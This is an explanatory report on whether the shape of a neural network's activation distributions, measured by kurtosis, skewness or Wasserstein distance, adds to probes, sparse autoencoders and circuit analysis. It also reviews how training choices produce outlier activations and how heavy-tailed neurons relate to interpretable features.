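# Can the distribution of a neural network's activations add to probing, feature methods and circuit analysis?

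## What is an activation distribution, and what do the established tools already measure?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers have three established ways of finding out what the network's activations, the numbers it produces internally for a given input, encode. They train a probe to read a named property off the activations, learn a dictionary of features that rebuilds the activations from a few parts, or trace the circuit of components behind a particular behaviour. It takes much less work to collect a lot of activations and draw a histogram. Some of these histograms look like the bell curve of a Gaussian (normal) distribution, while others have long tails, lean to one side or split into two humps. The question of whether shapes like these could add to the established tools was raised in a 2024 forum post,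 and the answer depends first on which histogram one means.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes each layer's new vector, leaving normalisation aside, as the sum of the old vector, the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, called its pre-activation, and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

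### Four different distributions

The simplest distribution to plot is one neuron's values across many tokens. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran Wikipedia text through several language models and recorded each neuron's weighted sum at every token, giving a histogram for each neuron.

A researcher can do the same with any direction in activation space by projecting every token's activation onto a unit vector and plotting the resulting numbers. A neuron's pre-activation is a case of this, because the neuron's weights define a direction, and the length of the weight vector and the bias only rescale and shift the histogram. A direction can also come from a probe or a feature dictionary, or be chosen at random.

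A different distribution comes from pooling all the coordinates of a single token's vector, as if they were repeated samples of one quantity. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used this version to test whether the coordinate axes are special. If they are not, features should point in random directions, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian. The pooled coordinates of their model were far from Gaussian, but they looked Gaussian after a random rotation of the same vectors. The pooled histogram therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though a rotation destroys no information.

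A toy case shows how far the per-neuron and the pooled views can come apart. Take four tokens and a residual stream with only six coordinates:

| | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Coord. 5 | Coord. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 11 |
| Token B | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 13 |
| Token C | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 13 |
| Token D | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

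Each column contains two values that occur equally often, so no coordinate's histogram has a tail. This includes coordinate 6, which is always large but hardly varies. Because every row contains that one huge value and five small ones, the histogram of each token's values, pooled across coordinates, has a long right tail.

Finally, the joint distribution describes whole activation vectors, including every dependence between coordinates. Looking at projections onto only a few directions can be misleading. For example, let x be a standard Gaussian and let y equal x or −x depending on a fair coin toss. Each coordinate is Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but the points lie on two diagonal lines, and projecting them onto either diagonal sends half of them to exactly zero. Similarly, a layer's joint distribution need not be Gaussian even if every neuron's activations look Gaussian.

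### Putting numbers on shape

For n numbers a₁, …, aₙ, write zᵢ = (aᵢ − μ)/σ for the standardised values. The usual statistics are then:

- Mean: μ = (1/n) Σ aᵢ
- Variance: σ² = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μ)²
- Skewness, for asymmetry: (1/n) Σ zᵢ³
- Excess kurtosis, for the weight of the tails: (1/n) Σ zᵢ⁴ − 3
- Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian: W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − Φ⁻¹(u)| du

In the last formula, F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the standardised numbers lie, and Φ⁻¹(u) is the same for a standard Gaussian. In practice, one sorts the numbers, pairs them with the values a Gaussian would have given, and averages the gaps. Sawmya and colleagues standardise first because the range of outputs varies widely between neurons and they wanted to compare only shape. A neuron they drew at random from the language model Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.050, and a very irregular one had 0.524. A variable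 that takes only the values +1 and −1, equally often, would score about 0.54.

Bimodality means that the density has two peaks, and no single number captures it well. An equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at +m and −m, each with standard deviation s, has two peaks only if m > s. A common rough measure is (skewness² + 1)/(excess kurtosis + 3), which is 1/3 for a Gaussian, 5/9 for a uniform distribution and 1 for a variable with just two values. But a strongly skewed distribution with one peak can also exceed 5/9, so looking at the histogram is still useful.

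In the table above, every column has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis −2, while the rows have skewness of about 1.6 and excess kurtosis of about 0.9. The rows' excess kurtosis could not be much higher with only six coordinates, because one dominating value among n gives at most n − 5 + 1/(n − 1). That limit is 1.2 for six coordinates but about 1,275 for the 1,280 coordinates of the model that Elhage and colleagues studied. High pooled kurtosis also does not show whether the same coordinate is large for every token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore pairs excess kurtosis with the ratio of the largest to the median coordinate, where each coordinate is measured by its mean absolute value across tokens. That ratio is 12 for the toy table.

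These statistics are not interchangeable. Suppose a neuron takes one value on French text and another on everything else. Its excess kurtosis is −2 if half the tokens are French and about 95 if 1% are. In general it is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, where p is the share of French tokens. At a share of about 21%, the excess kurtosis is 0, the same as a Gaussian's, even though the neuron takes only two values. The Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian avoids this problem because it is zero only when the distribution is Gaussian.

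These statistics also pick out different neurons in real models. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B by several statistics and compared the top 1% on each list. Their overlap scores imply that, depending on the layer, the Wasserstein list shared 39% to 69% of its neurons with the list for absolute skewness, but only 15% to 44% with the list for absolute excess kurtosis. A finding about "non-Gaussian neurons" selected by one statistic may therefore not apply to those selected by another.

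Kurtosis also has two conventions. Elhage and colleagues report the plain fourth moment, so a Gaussian scores 3. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, subtract 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Unless the convention is stated, a kurtosis of 3 can therefore mean that a distribution is Gaussian or that it is as heavy-tailed as the Laplace distribution, which is two exponential tails placed back to back.

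### What the established tools take in and give back

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. In the standard picture, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. When features outnumber dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. This interference is tolerable if few features are present at a time. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can respond to several things without it.

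A linear probe takes activations with labels, such as "French" or "not French", and produces a direction, a threshold and an accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from that place in the network, but not that the network uses it. A poor linear readout does not prove that the property is absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear reconstruction explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A decoder that first replaces negative values of h with zero explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05.

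A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. From a large collection of activations at one place in the network, it learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than there are dimensions, and an encoder that picks a few of them for each activation. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction, z the list of feature strengths and λ the weight on the sparsity penalty. Researchers then name the resulting candidate features by looking at the texts that activate them most. Good reconstruction shows only that a sparse description of the activations exists. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores for how well such names fit can fail to tell a trained network from one with random weights. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested SAEs where the true features were known, and found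 that many of the learned directions were substantially wrong and that SAE features gave no advantage over probing the raw activations.

Circuit analysis starts from a behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence, and a set of inputs that call for it. The researcher replaces the activation of one component at a time, either with a fixed value (ablation) or with its value on a different input (patching), and measures how the output changes. The result is a subgraph of the attention heads, MLPs or features that carry the behaviour, and the connections between them. This provides causal evidence, which probes and SAEs do not supply by themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore classes linear probes as useful clues that fall short of a mechanistic explanation. However, circuit analysis covers only the behaviour and inputs the researcher chose,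 and because networks often process the same information in several places, a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from lowest to highest: (1) the activation encodes the feature, (2) a stated kind of decoder can read it, (3) the method has found its actual direction, (4) the reconstruction can replace the original activation, (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour, and (6) the account predicts the results of new interventions. Probes work at the bottom of this scale, SAEs aim at the middle and circuit analysis aims at the top. A histogram by itself does not reach even the lowest level, which requires a particular feature whose value one can try to predict.

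### Three meanings of "complement"

That does not make histograms useless, but it does mean that "distribution shape complements the other tools" can be three rather different claims.

The most ambitious claim is that shape contains information the other tools cannot recover. This is hard to show, because a probe or an SAE could use the same activations that the histogram is made from. In the example with two features in one number, the histogram has three spikes, at −1, 0 and 1, which show structure that a linear reconstruction handles badly. But the decoder with a cut-off reads both features almost perfectly, so a fair comparison has to use a competent probe. Shape is more likely to add information about the whole population of tokens, such as whether a property is graded or all-or-nothing, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

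A more modest claim is that the shape of the distribution gives the same answer as the established tools with less computation, or without labels. A histogram takes one pass over some text, whereas probes need labelled examples, SAEs need a training run and circuit analysis needs many interventions. For this claim, agreement with the established method counts as success, provided that the histogram does save computation or labelling.

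Shape might instead be useful only for deciding where to look. A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a statistic that ranks them can help even if it doesn't explain any of them. One example uses weights rather than activations. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measured how strongly each neuron's output weights promote every word in the vocabulary and took the kurtosis of those scores. Among neurons in Llama-2-7B already known to encode a single concept, the median neuron's kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of randomly sampled neurons from the same layers. The equivalent test for activations is whether ranking by shape finds important neurons or directions more often than chance, and more often than ranking by something simpler, such as variance.

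The evidence below has to be judged against each of these three claims separately, because a statistic can be very useful for deciding where to look and still contain no information that a probe wouldn't find.

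## What shapes do activations take in trained models, and how much is a by-product of training?

In January 2023, two researchers posted a survey of the internals of OpenAI's GPT-2 language models on an online forum. They pooled the residual-stream values from a sequence of tokens in GPT-2 Medium and found a nearly Gaussian distribution, both near the input and deeper in the model. They suggested this was due to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many weakly related quantities tend towards a Gaussian. They also found a few coordinates with extreme values, which stayed the same across tokens and layers. Setting these outliers to zero made the model's predictions considerably worse, but the researchers could not explain why.

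Several readers doubted that the distribution was Gaussian. One found that an exponential decay fitted the published tails well and a Gaussian did not. Another had seen similar tails in earlier work and recommended the logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian in the middle but has roughly exponential tails. The difference is easy to miss on a plot, but a value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 4,300 draws from a logistic distribution, compared with once in 1.7 million from a Gaussian.

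The 2024 forum post that proposed using shape alongside the established tools tested this on three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia, a family of open research models. It ran 24,000 sentences through them, 200 for each pairing of ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as an angry tone or the Japanese language. For each pairing and layer, it pooled the residual-stream values and identified the family of distributions that fit them best. In Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fit best 85% of the time. In GPT-2, they fit best only about 42% of the time, and Student's t distribution, which has much heavier tails, fit best 37% of the time. Neither fit the final layer of the smallest Pythia model, where the values formed two almost perfectly symmetrical humps.

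The best-fitting distribution on a list may still fit poorly, and pooling values with different scales can create heavy tails. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2 has an excess kurtosis of about 1.1, close to the logistic distribution's 1.2. Student's t distribution is also a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, as a reader of the 2023 survey pointed out. So the logistic fits could simply reflect differences in scale between tokens or coordinates. Standardising each coordinate and each token's vector before fitting would help to test this.

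The post also reported small secondary modes, or bumps, on both sides of the main peak. The number of bumps on the right stayed fairly constant through the layers, while the number on the left tended to fall. The bumps were clearest for Japanese text, especially in early layers, and the post suggested that the models might keep separate channels for Japanese. But outlier coordinates could also produce such bumps. GPT-2 Small has 768 coordinates, so each supplies one in every 768 pooled values. If a coordinate stays near one large value, its values pile up at one spot in the tail. The 2023 survey had found both a positive and a negative outlier coordinate in GPT-2 Small. Checking which coordinates the values in each bump come from would show whether outliers explain the bumps.

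The author did not expect distributional analysis to become a primary tool and offered the post's results as hints for later work, including heavier-tailed models for anomaly detection.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, found similar shapes in newer models. Hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B were mostly single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. They judged this from histograms and did not compare how well different families of distributions fit. Their method models the queries that future tokens will use to look up earlier ones as Gaussian, and discards the stored tokens that those queries are least likely to need. The mean and covariance were enough for this purpose. With half of the stored tokens discarded, Qwen3-8B scored 94.7 on a long-context benchmark, compared with 95.3 when it kept them all.

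Activations can look Gaussian in a histogram and still have very high kurtosis. In Llama-3.1-8B, kurtosis across coordinates is about 1,227 at the first token and 55 on average, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. This comes from a few extreme activations that are too rare to stand out on an ordinary plot but dominate any statistic that raises values to the fourth power.

### Why the axes should not matter

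These extreme values are mathematically odd. Attention modules and MLPs read from the residual stream through weight matrices and write back to it through others. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting those matrices to match would give a model with the same outputs but different coordinates. If training is equally likely to produce any of these versions, each feature should point in a random direction, with about 1/√d of its strength on each of the d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3%, so no single coordinate should stand out.

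Elhage and colleagues turned this into a prediction about kurtosis. One token's vector is h = Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. If the directions are random, each coordinate of h is a weighted sum of Gaussian draws, so it is itself Gaussian, with the same variance, Σ fᵢ²/d, for every coordinate. The coordinates of h therefore look like d draws from a single Gaussian, and their plain kurtosis should be 3 however sparse or skewed the feature strengths are.

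A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out special axes, since it could also arise with them if the features had Gaussian strengths. Because the argument concerns one token at a time, the researchers calculated kurtosis for each token and then averaged the results. Pooling many tokens would have mixed tokens of different scales.

The researchers tested the prediction on a 200-million-parameter model. Over about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once. Kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 after the random rotation described earlier. This drop showed that the coordinate axes were special, so the researchers examined possible causes.

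LayerNorm, which rescales each module's input from the residual stream, was the first suspected cause of the heavy tails. It subtracts the average across coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. A model trained with a version that does neither performed just as well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

Rounding error was another possible cause, since computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour keeping large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But rotating the weights of a finished model changed its loss by less than the loss varies between training runs. The researchers then trained two models with random rotations built in. In one, every module read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same rotation, while in the other, each read and write had its own. Both models trained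 as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers looked at the vectors in the coordinates that the modules used for their computations. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained.

So the outliers arise when all the layers compute in the same coordinates, and the model does not need the outliers to perform well. The most likely remaining cause was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Elhage and colleagues proposed this only tentatively, because they had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

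### Changing the optimizer

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, follows a path that depends on the choice of axes for the weights, unlike plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, while Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If two weights have gradient (3, 4), SGD moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD takes the same step as before, but Adam moves only along the new first axis, which is the 3-to-4 direction in the old coordinates.

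In 2024, two researchers trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories using either Adam or SGD with momentum. The activations' excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a broader comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. In models without the other axis-dependent parts, plain kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp (a relative of Adam), 5.0 with SGD with momentum and 3.2 with SGD alone. The models trained with SGD alone also predicted text much worse, even with eight times as many training steps. To lower kurtosis without worsening prediction, they designed OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates and rotates the resulting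 step back. Models trained with OrthoAdam had a kurtosis of 3.0 and predicted text about as well as those trained with Adam.

That is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes matters, but it was not the only cause. When the researchers kept OrthoAdam but restored a separate learned scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to between 188 and 381. Elhage and colleagues had shown that heavy tails can arise without LayerNorm's dependence on the axes, but that doesn't rule out LayerNorm producing them too.

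The attention mechanism also contributed. The softmax function makes each head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere, and usually puts it on the first token. Kaul and colleagues modified softmax so that the weights could add up to less. The results from longer training runs, again with 130 million parameters, separate the two effects:

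| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at later tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 | 22.9 |
| Modified | Adam | 175 | 144 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | about 450 | 20 | 23.1 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 | 22.8 |

Changing the optimizer mostly affected the later tokens, and changing softmax mostly affected the first. Together, the changes turned large values away from the axes and also shrank the first token's activation vector. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 2,048 coordinates, the largest value at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from about 56,800 to 182. If the vector had kept its length, spreading a value of 56,800 evenly over all 2,048 coordinates would still have left about 1,255 in each.

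He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, offer a way to see how architecture and optimizer fit together. They measure the size of each coordinate by its root mean square across tokens, sⱼ, and define kurtosis as K = mean(s⁴)/mean(s²)². This equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so their figures are not comparable with those above. Let X be the table of activations, with n tokens as rows and d coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then:

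n²d·K + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

The right-hand side adds up the squared dot products between all pairs of tokens, so it is large when different tokens have similar vectors. Rotating the axes doesn't change this total, only how it is split between the two terms on the left. Similarity between tokens therefore limits how high K can go, and the choice of axes determines how close K gets to that limit. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, K peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

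SOAP is an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in learned, rotated coordinates. In a smaller model, replacing Adam with SOAP cut K from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved predictions. Also removing the normalisation layers cut K to 1.2.

In the largest test, changing the optimizer for most weights left large outliers in place. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens of training. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon, an optimizer that does not rescale weights one by one. The Muon model still used Adam for its token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and had a learned scale for each coordinate. Switching to a single scale and passing the embeddings through an extra learned matrix reduced excess kurtosis to 0.04, while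 either change alone left it at 67 or more. The outliers did not return when the full version was trained on a trillion tokens.

Two other results suggest that the optimizer is not the only cause. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a study of distillation (training one model to imitate another), found only small differences between the activation distributions of models trained with Adam and Muon. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) found that changing the architecture lowered the kurtosis of some activations by up to several orders of magnitude with no loss of performance.

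A heavy tail across coordinates can thus come from the training recipe and need not mean that the coordinates stand for anything. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) removes the outliers after training by rotating the model's hidden state. The rotation doesn't change the output, and the model can then run with 4-bit numbers.

This is a problem for pooled histograms and for histograms of single residual-stream coordinates. It is much less of a problem for projections onto a direction that a probe or feature dictionary has found, because rotating the activations and the direction together leaves every projected value unchanged. In MLP layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation whichever optimizer is used.

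### What the outliers do

By-products of training can still have a function. The best-studied examples are massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, usually including the first. By a common definition, their magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which have unusually large values across many or all tokens.

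*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations form in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, mainly MLPs, compute roughly the square of a token's projection onto a particular direction and write the result into several coordinates. The first token projects strongly onto this direction because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it in the same way whatever the prompt. Most other tokens barely project onto it. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. These activations persist through the middle layers until late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations emerge in a single layer, with no gradual build-up.

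When the next module normalises a vector with a few huge coordinates, it divides by the vector's overall size, which shrinks the other coordinates to nearly zero. Attention heads then receive almost identical inputs from different tokens with such vectors. Sun and colleagues argue that these near-constant vectors work as implicit parameters, which heads can use as a default place to put unneeded attention. A massive activation therefore carries a lot of information about a token's position and very little about its content. Setting outliers to zero can still do damage, because the rest of the network relies on them as constants.

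The constant does not have to take this form, though. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the largest activation in their standard version reached 3,818. Turning off weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, raised this to 12,275 and made predictions slightly worse. Adding a normalisation step after each block instead cut it to 520 and slightly improved predictions, and almost as many heads as in the standard version still concentrated on the first token. Park and colleagues likewise found that heads in their outlier-free model still favoured the first token.

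Massive activations may be more useful during training than afterwards. The first token receives gradients from every token that attends to it, and normalisation divides these gradients by the size of the first token's vector. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that models learn massive activations at the first token to limit the combined gradient. Weakening the gradient by other means largely suppressed massive activations but left the attention pattern in place, which supports this explanation.

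McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that the size of the whole vector governs this effect. Removing the largest coordinate changed the vector's root mean square by only about 5%, and the gradient shifted accordingly, as it did when they removed other large coordinates. Which coordinates become large depends partly on chance. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. Within each training run, the largest coordinates were set early and then stayed the same across unrelated texts. A researcher who labelled coordinate 357 as a feature in one of these models would be unlikely to find it in another, even though all three had the same kind of mechanism.

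*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in many models, outlier dimensions in the last layer push predictions towards frequent words. This is a sensible default for predicting text, and the other dimensions together can override it when the context calls for a rarer word. Discovering this function required examining how the outlier dimensions affected the model's output, because it can't be inferred from the tails of the activation distribution alone.

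## Why might a non-Gaussian direction be a meaningful one, and do feature methods already exploit this?

Heavy tails across the coordinates of one token can come from the training recipe alone. Heavy tails along a single direction, measured across many tokens, have another possible explanation, which is that the direction lines up with something the network represents. If an activation h is again a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, its projection onto a unit vector v is

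v · h = Σ fᵢ (v · dᵢ)

A random direction v overlaps slightly with every feature, so projecting activations onto it adds up many small, roughly unrelated terms, and the sum looks Gaussian by the central limit theorem. But if v points along one rare feature, that feature's term can be much larger than the rest. The histogram of projections then has a Gaussian-looking hump around zero, from tokens where only other features contribute, and a long tail from the few tokens where the rare feature is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) gives this as a reason to expect features to have heavy tails.

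In 1974, Jerome Friedman and John Tukey published an algorithm for projection pursuit, which searches high-dimensional data for projections with interesting structure. Peter Huber's 1985 survey of the method treated the Gaussian as the least interesting shape. One reason is that Gaussian projections are common. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, and *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gave a quantitative version of this limiting result for finite data. The theorem covers even highly structured data, so a Gaussian histogram is weak evidence that structure is absent. A non-Gaussian histogram is more informative because few directions produce one.

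However, *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) notes that most projections look like mixtures of Gaussians with different scales. This matters for language models because some tokens have much longer vectors than others. If the Gaussians' variance s² differs between tokens, the projection's excess kurtosis is 3 × Var(s²)/mean(s²)². Suppose one token in 1,000 has a vector ten times as long as the rest. The excess kurtosis in a typical direction is then about 24, even if no feature lies along it. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length before projecting removes this effect.

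### How kurtosis adds up

The central limit theorem describes what happens when many features mix. Kurtosis also has an exact rule for any number of independent features. Take two independent quantities X and Y with mean zero and variances V and W. Expanding the fourth power of their sum, and dropping the terms that average to zero, gives

E[(X + Y)⁴] = E[X⁴] + 6VW + E[Y⁴]

A Gaussian with the same total variance would have a fourth moment of 3(V + W)² = 3V² + 6VW + 3W². Subtracting this cancels the 6VW and leaves (E[X⁴] − 3V²) + (E[Y⁴] − 3W²). The excess over a Gaussian therefore simply adds up, and the same holds for more than two features. Dividing by the square of the total variance gives the excess kurtosis of the projection:

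κ = Σ wᵢ² κᵢ

Here κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i and wᵢ is its share of the variance. Because the formula squares the shares, mixing lowers kurtosis quickly. An on-off feature that is active on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95 by itself, which leads to these values:

| What the projection contains | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| One such feature and nothing else | 95 |
| One such feature with half the variance, plus Gaussian noise | 24 |
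| One such feature with a tenth of the variance, plus Gaussian noise | 0.95 |
| 100 such features with equal shares | 0.95 |

So a high value suggests that a few features dominate, but a value near 1 could come from one feature that stands out a little or from a hundred that don't stand out at all.

The formula also shows why a search for non-Gaussian directions can find individual features. If all the features have the same positive kurtosis, Σ wᵢ² is largest when a single feature supplies all the variance. Independent component analysis (ICA) builds on this. It assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources and tries to recover those sources. It first centres the data and "whitens" them, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. The directions then differ only in the shape of their distributions, and ICA rotates the axes until the projections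 are as non-Gaussian as possible.

An on-off feature that is active about 21% of the time has zero excess kurtosis, so it adds nothing to a direction's excess kurtosis, however much of the variance it supplies. More common features have negative excess kurtosis and can cancel out rare ones. If a feature that is active half the time supplies 87% of the variance and a 1% feature supplies the rest, the direction's excess kurtosis is about zero. Skewness helps in some of these cases. It is about 1.4 for the 21% feature, but zero for a feature that is active exactly half the time. A search for high kurtosis therefore favors rare features and can miss broad ones, such as the language or genre of a text.

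Independence is also a strong assumption. For example, features for legal terms and court citations are likely to be active in the same documents. If a hundred features are always active together, their sum has the same heavy tail as any one of them, so a direction can be far from Gaussian without isolating a single feature.

### Do heavy tails go with interpretability?

Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on SAE features from small Pythia models. GPT-4 described each feature from texts that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was the feature's interpretability score. The text of appendix C.4 reports that these scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the skewness of a feature's activations and 0.24 with their kurtosis, but the table beside it gives 0.20 and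 0.15. The table's correlations for the mean and variance are −0.09 and 0.02.

Shape therefore correlated with the scores only slightly better than the mean or variance did. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. Part of the correlation may also come from the scoring method, which mixed texts that strongly activated the feature with random texts. These two groups are easy to tell apart when a feature is inactive on most tokens and very active on a few. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* also found that scores of this kind can fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

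Cunningham and colleagues also found that the coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. Since these coordinates often contain outliers, this is some evidence that a heavy tail is not enough to make a direction interpretable.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that activated on the same inputs in different versions of a model, rather than using interpretability scores. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seed. For every neuron in one version, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the others, then subtracted its highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met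 this threshold.

The universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis for their layers. Their pre-activations were usually negative but occasionally very positive, as expected of a neuron that detects one rare thing. The other neurons typically had a skewness of about 0 and a plain kurtosis of about 3, like a Gaussian. Many universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular word, and others to a comma in the previous position, to plural forms or to medical text. For 18 of the 26 English letters, a universal neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

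This is better evidence than the correlations with interpretability scores, but it only shows that universal neurons tend to have heavy tails. To use shape to find universal neurons, we would also need to know how many heavy-tailed neurons are not universal, and that number could be large because so few neurons are universal. Some of the heavy tails are also not very interesting. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 apparent duplicates that responded to the token marking the start of a text. Researchers who study Wasserstein neurons even interpret a non-Gaussian shape in the opposite way, as a sign that a neuron must separate many different inputs.

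The baseline may contribute too. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that GPT-2 Medium's smaller share of universal neurons, compared with GPT-2 Small's, could come from the subtracted baseline rather than a real difference between the models. Subtracting the baseline might also favour heavy-tailed neurons. A random mixture mostly follows the layer's common patterns, so it will rarely match a neuron that is almost always inactive, and the subtraction will barely lower that neuron's score.

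*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the matching on five versions of GPT-2 Small, using 5 million tokens and three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of those found at one point were still universal at the next. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the others, which the paper describes as all the remaining neurons, about 95% of the total. It would be surprising if a model barely changed without them, so the size of this contrast needs checking. The study replicates the existence of universal neurons but not the shape of their activation distributions, because it did not measure skewness or kurtosis.

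*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) later returned to using distribution shape to find directions, by applying ICA to activations from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Experts tried to label 50 randomly chosen ICA directions from each model. They labelled 142 of the 150, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert then wrote new sentences that should or should not activate each of these 127 directions if its label was correct. The results fully supported 121 of the labels and partly supported the other six. But the test covered only ICA directions, so it doesn't show how many random directions in activation space would have received a convincing label.

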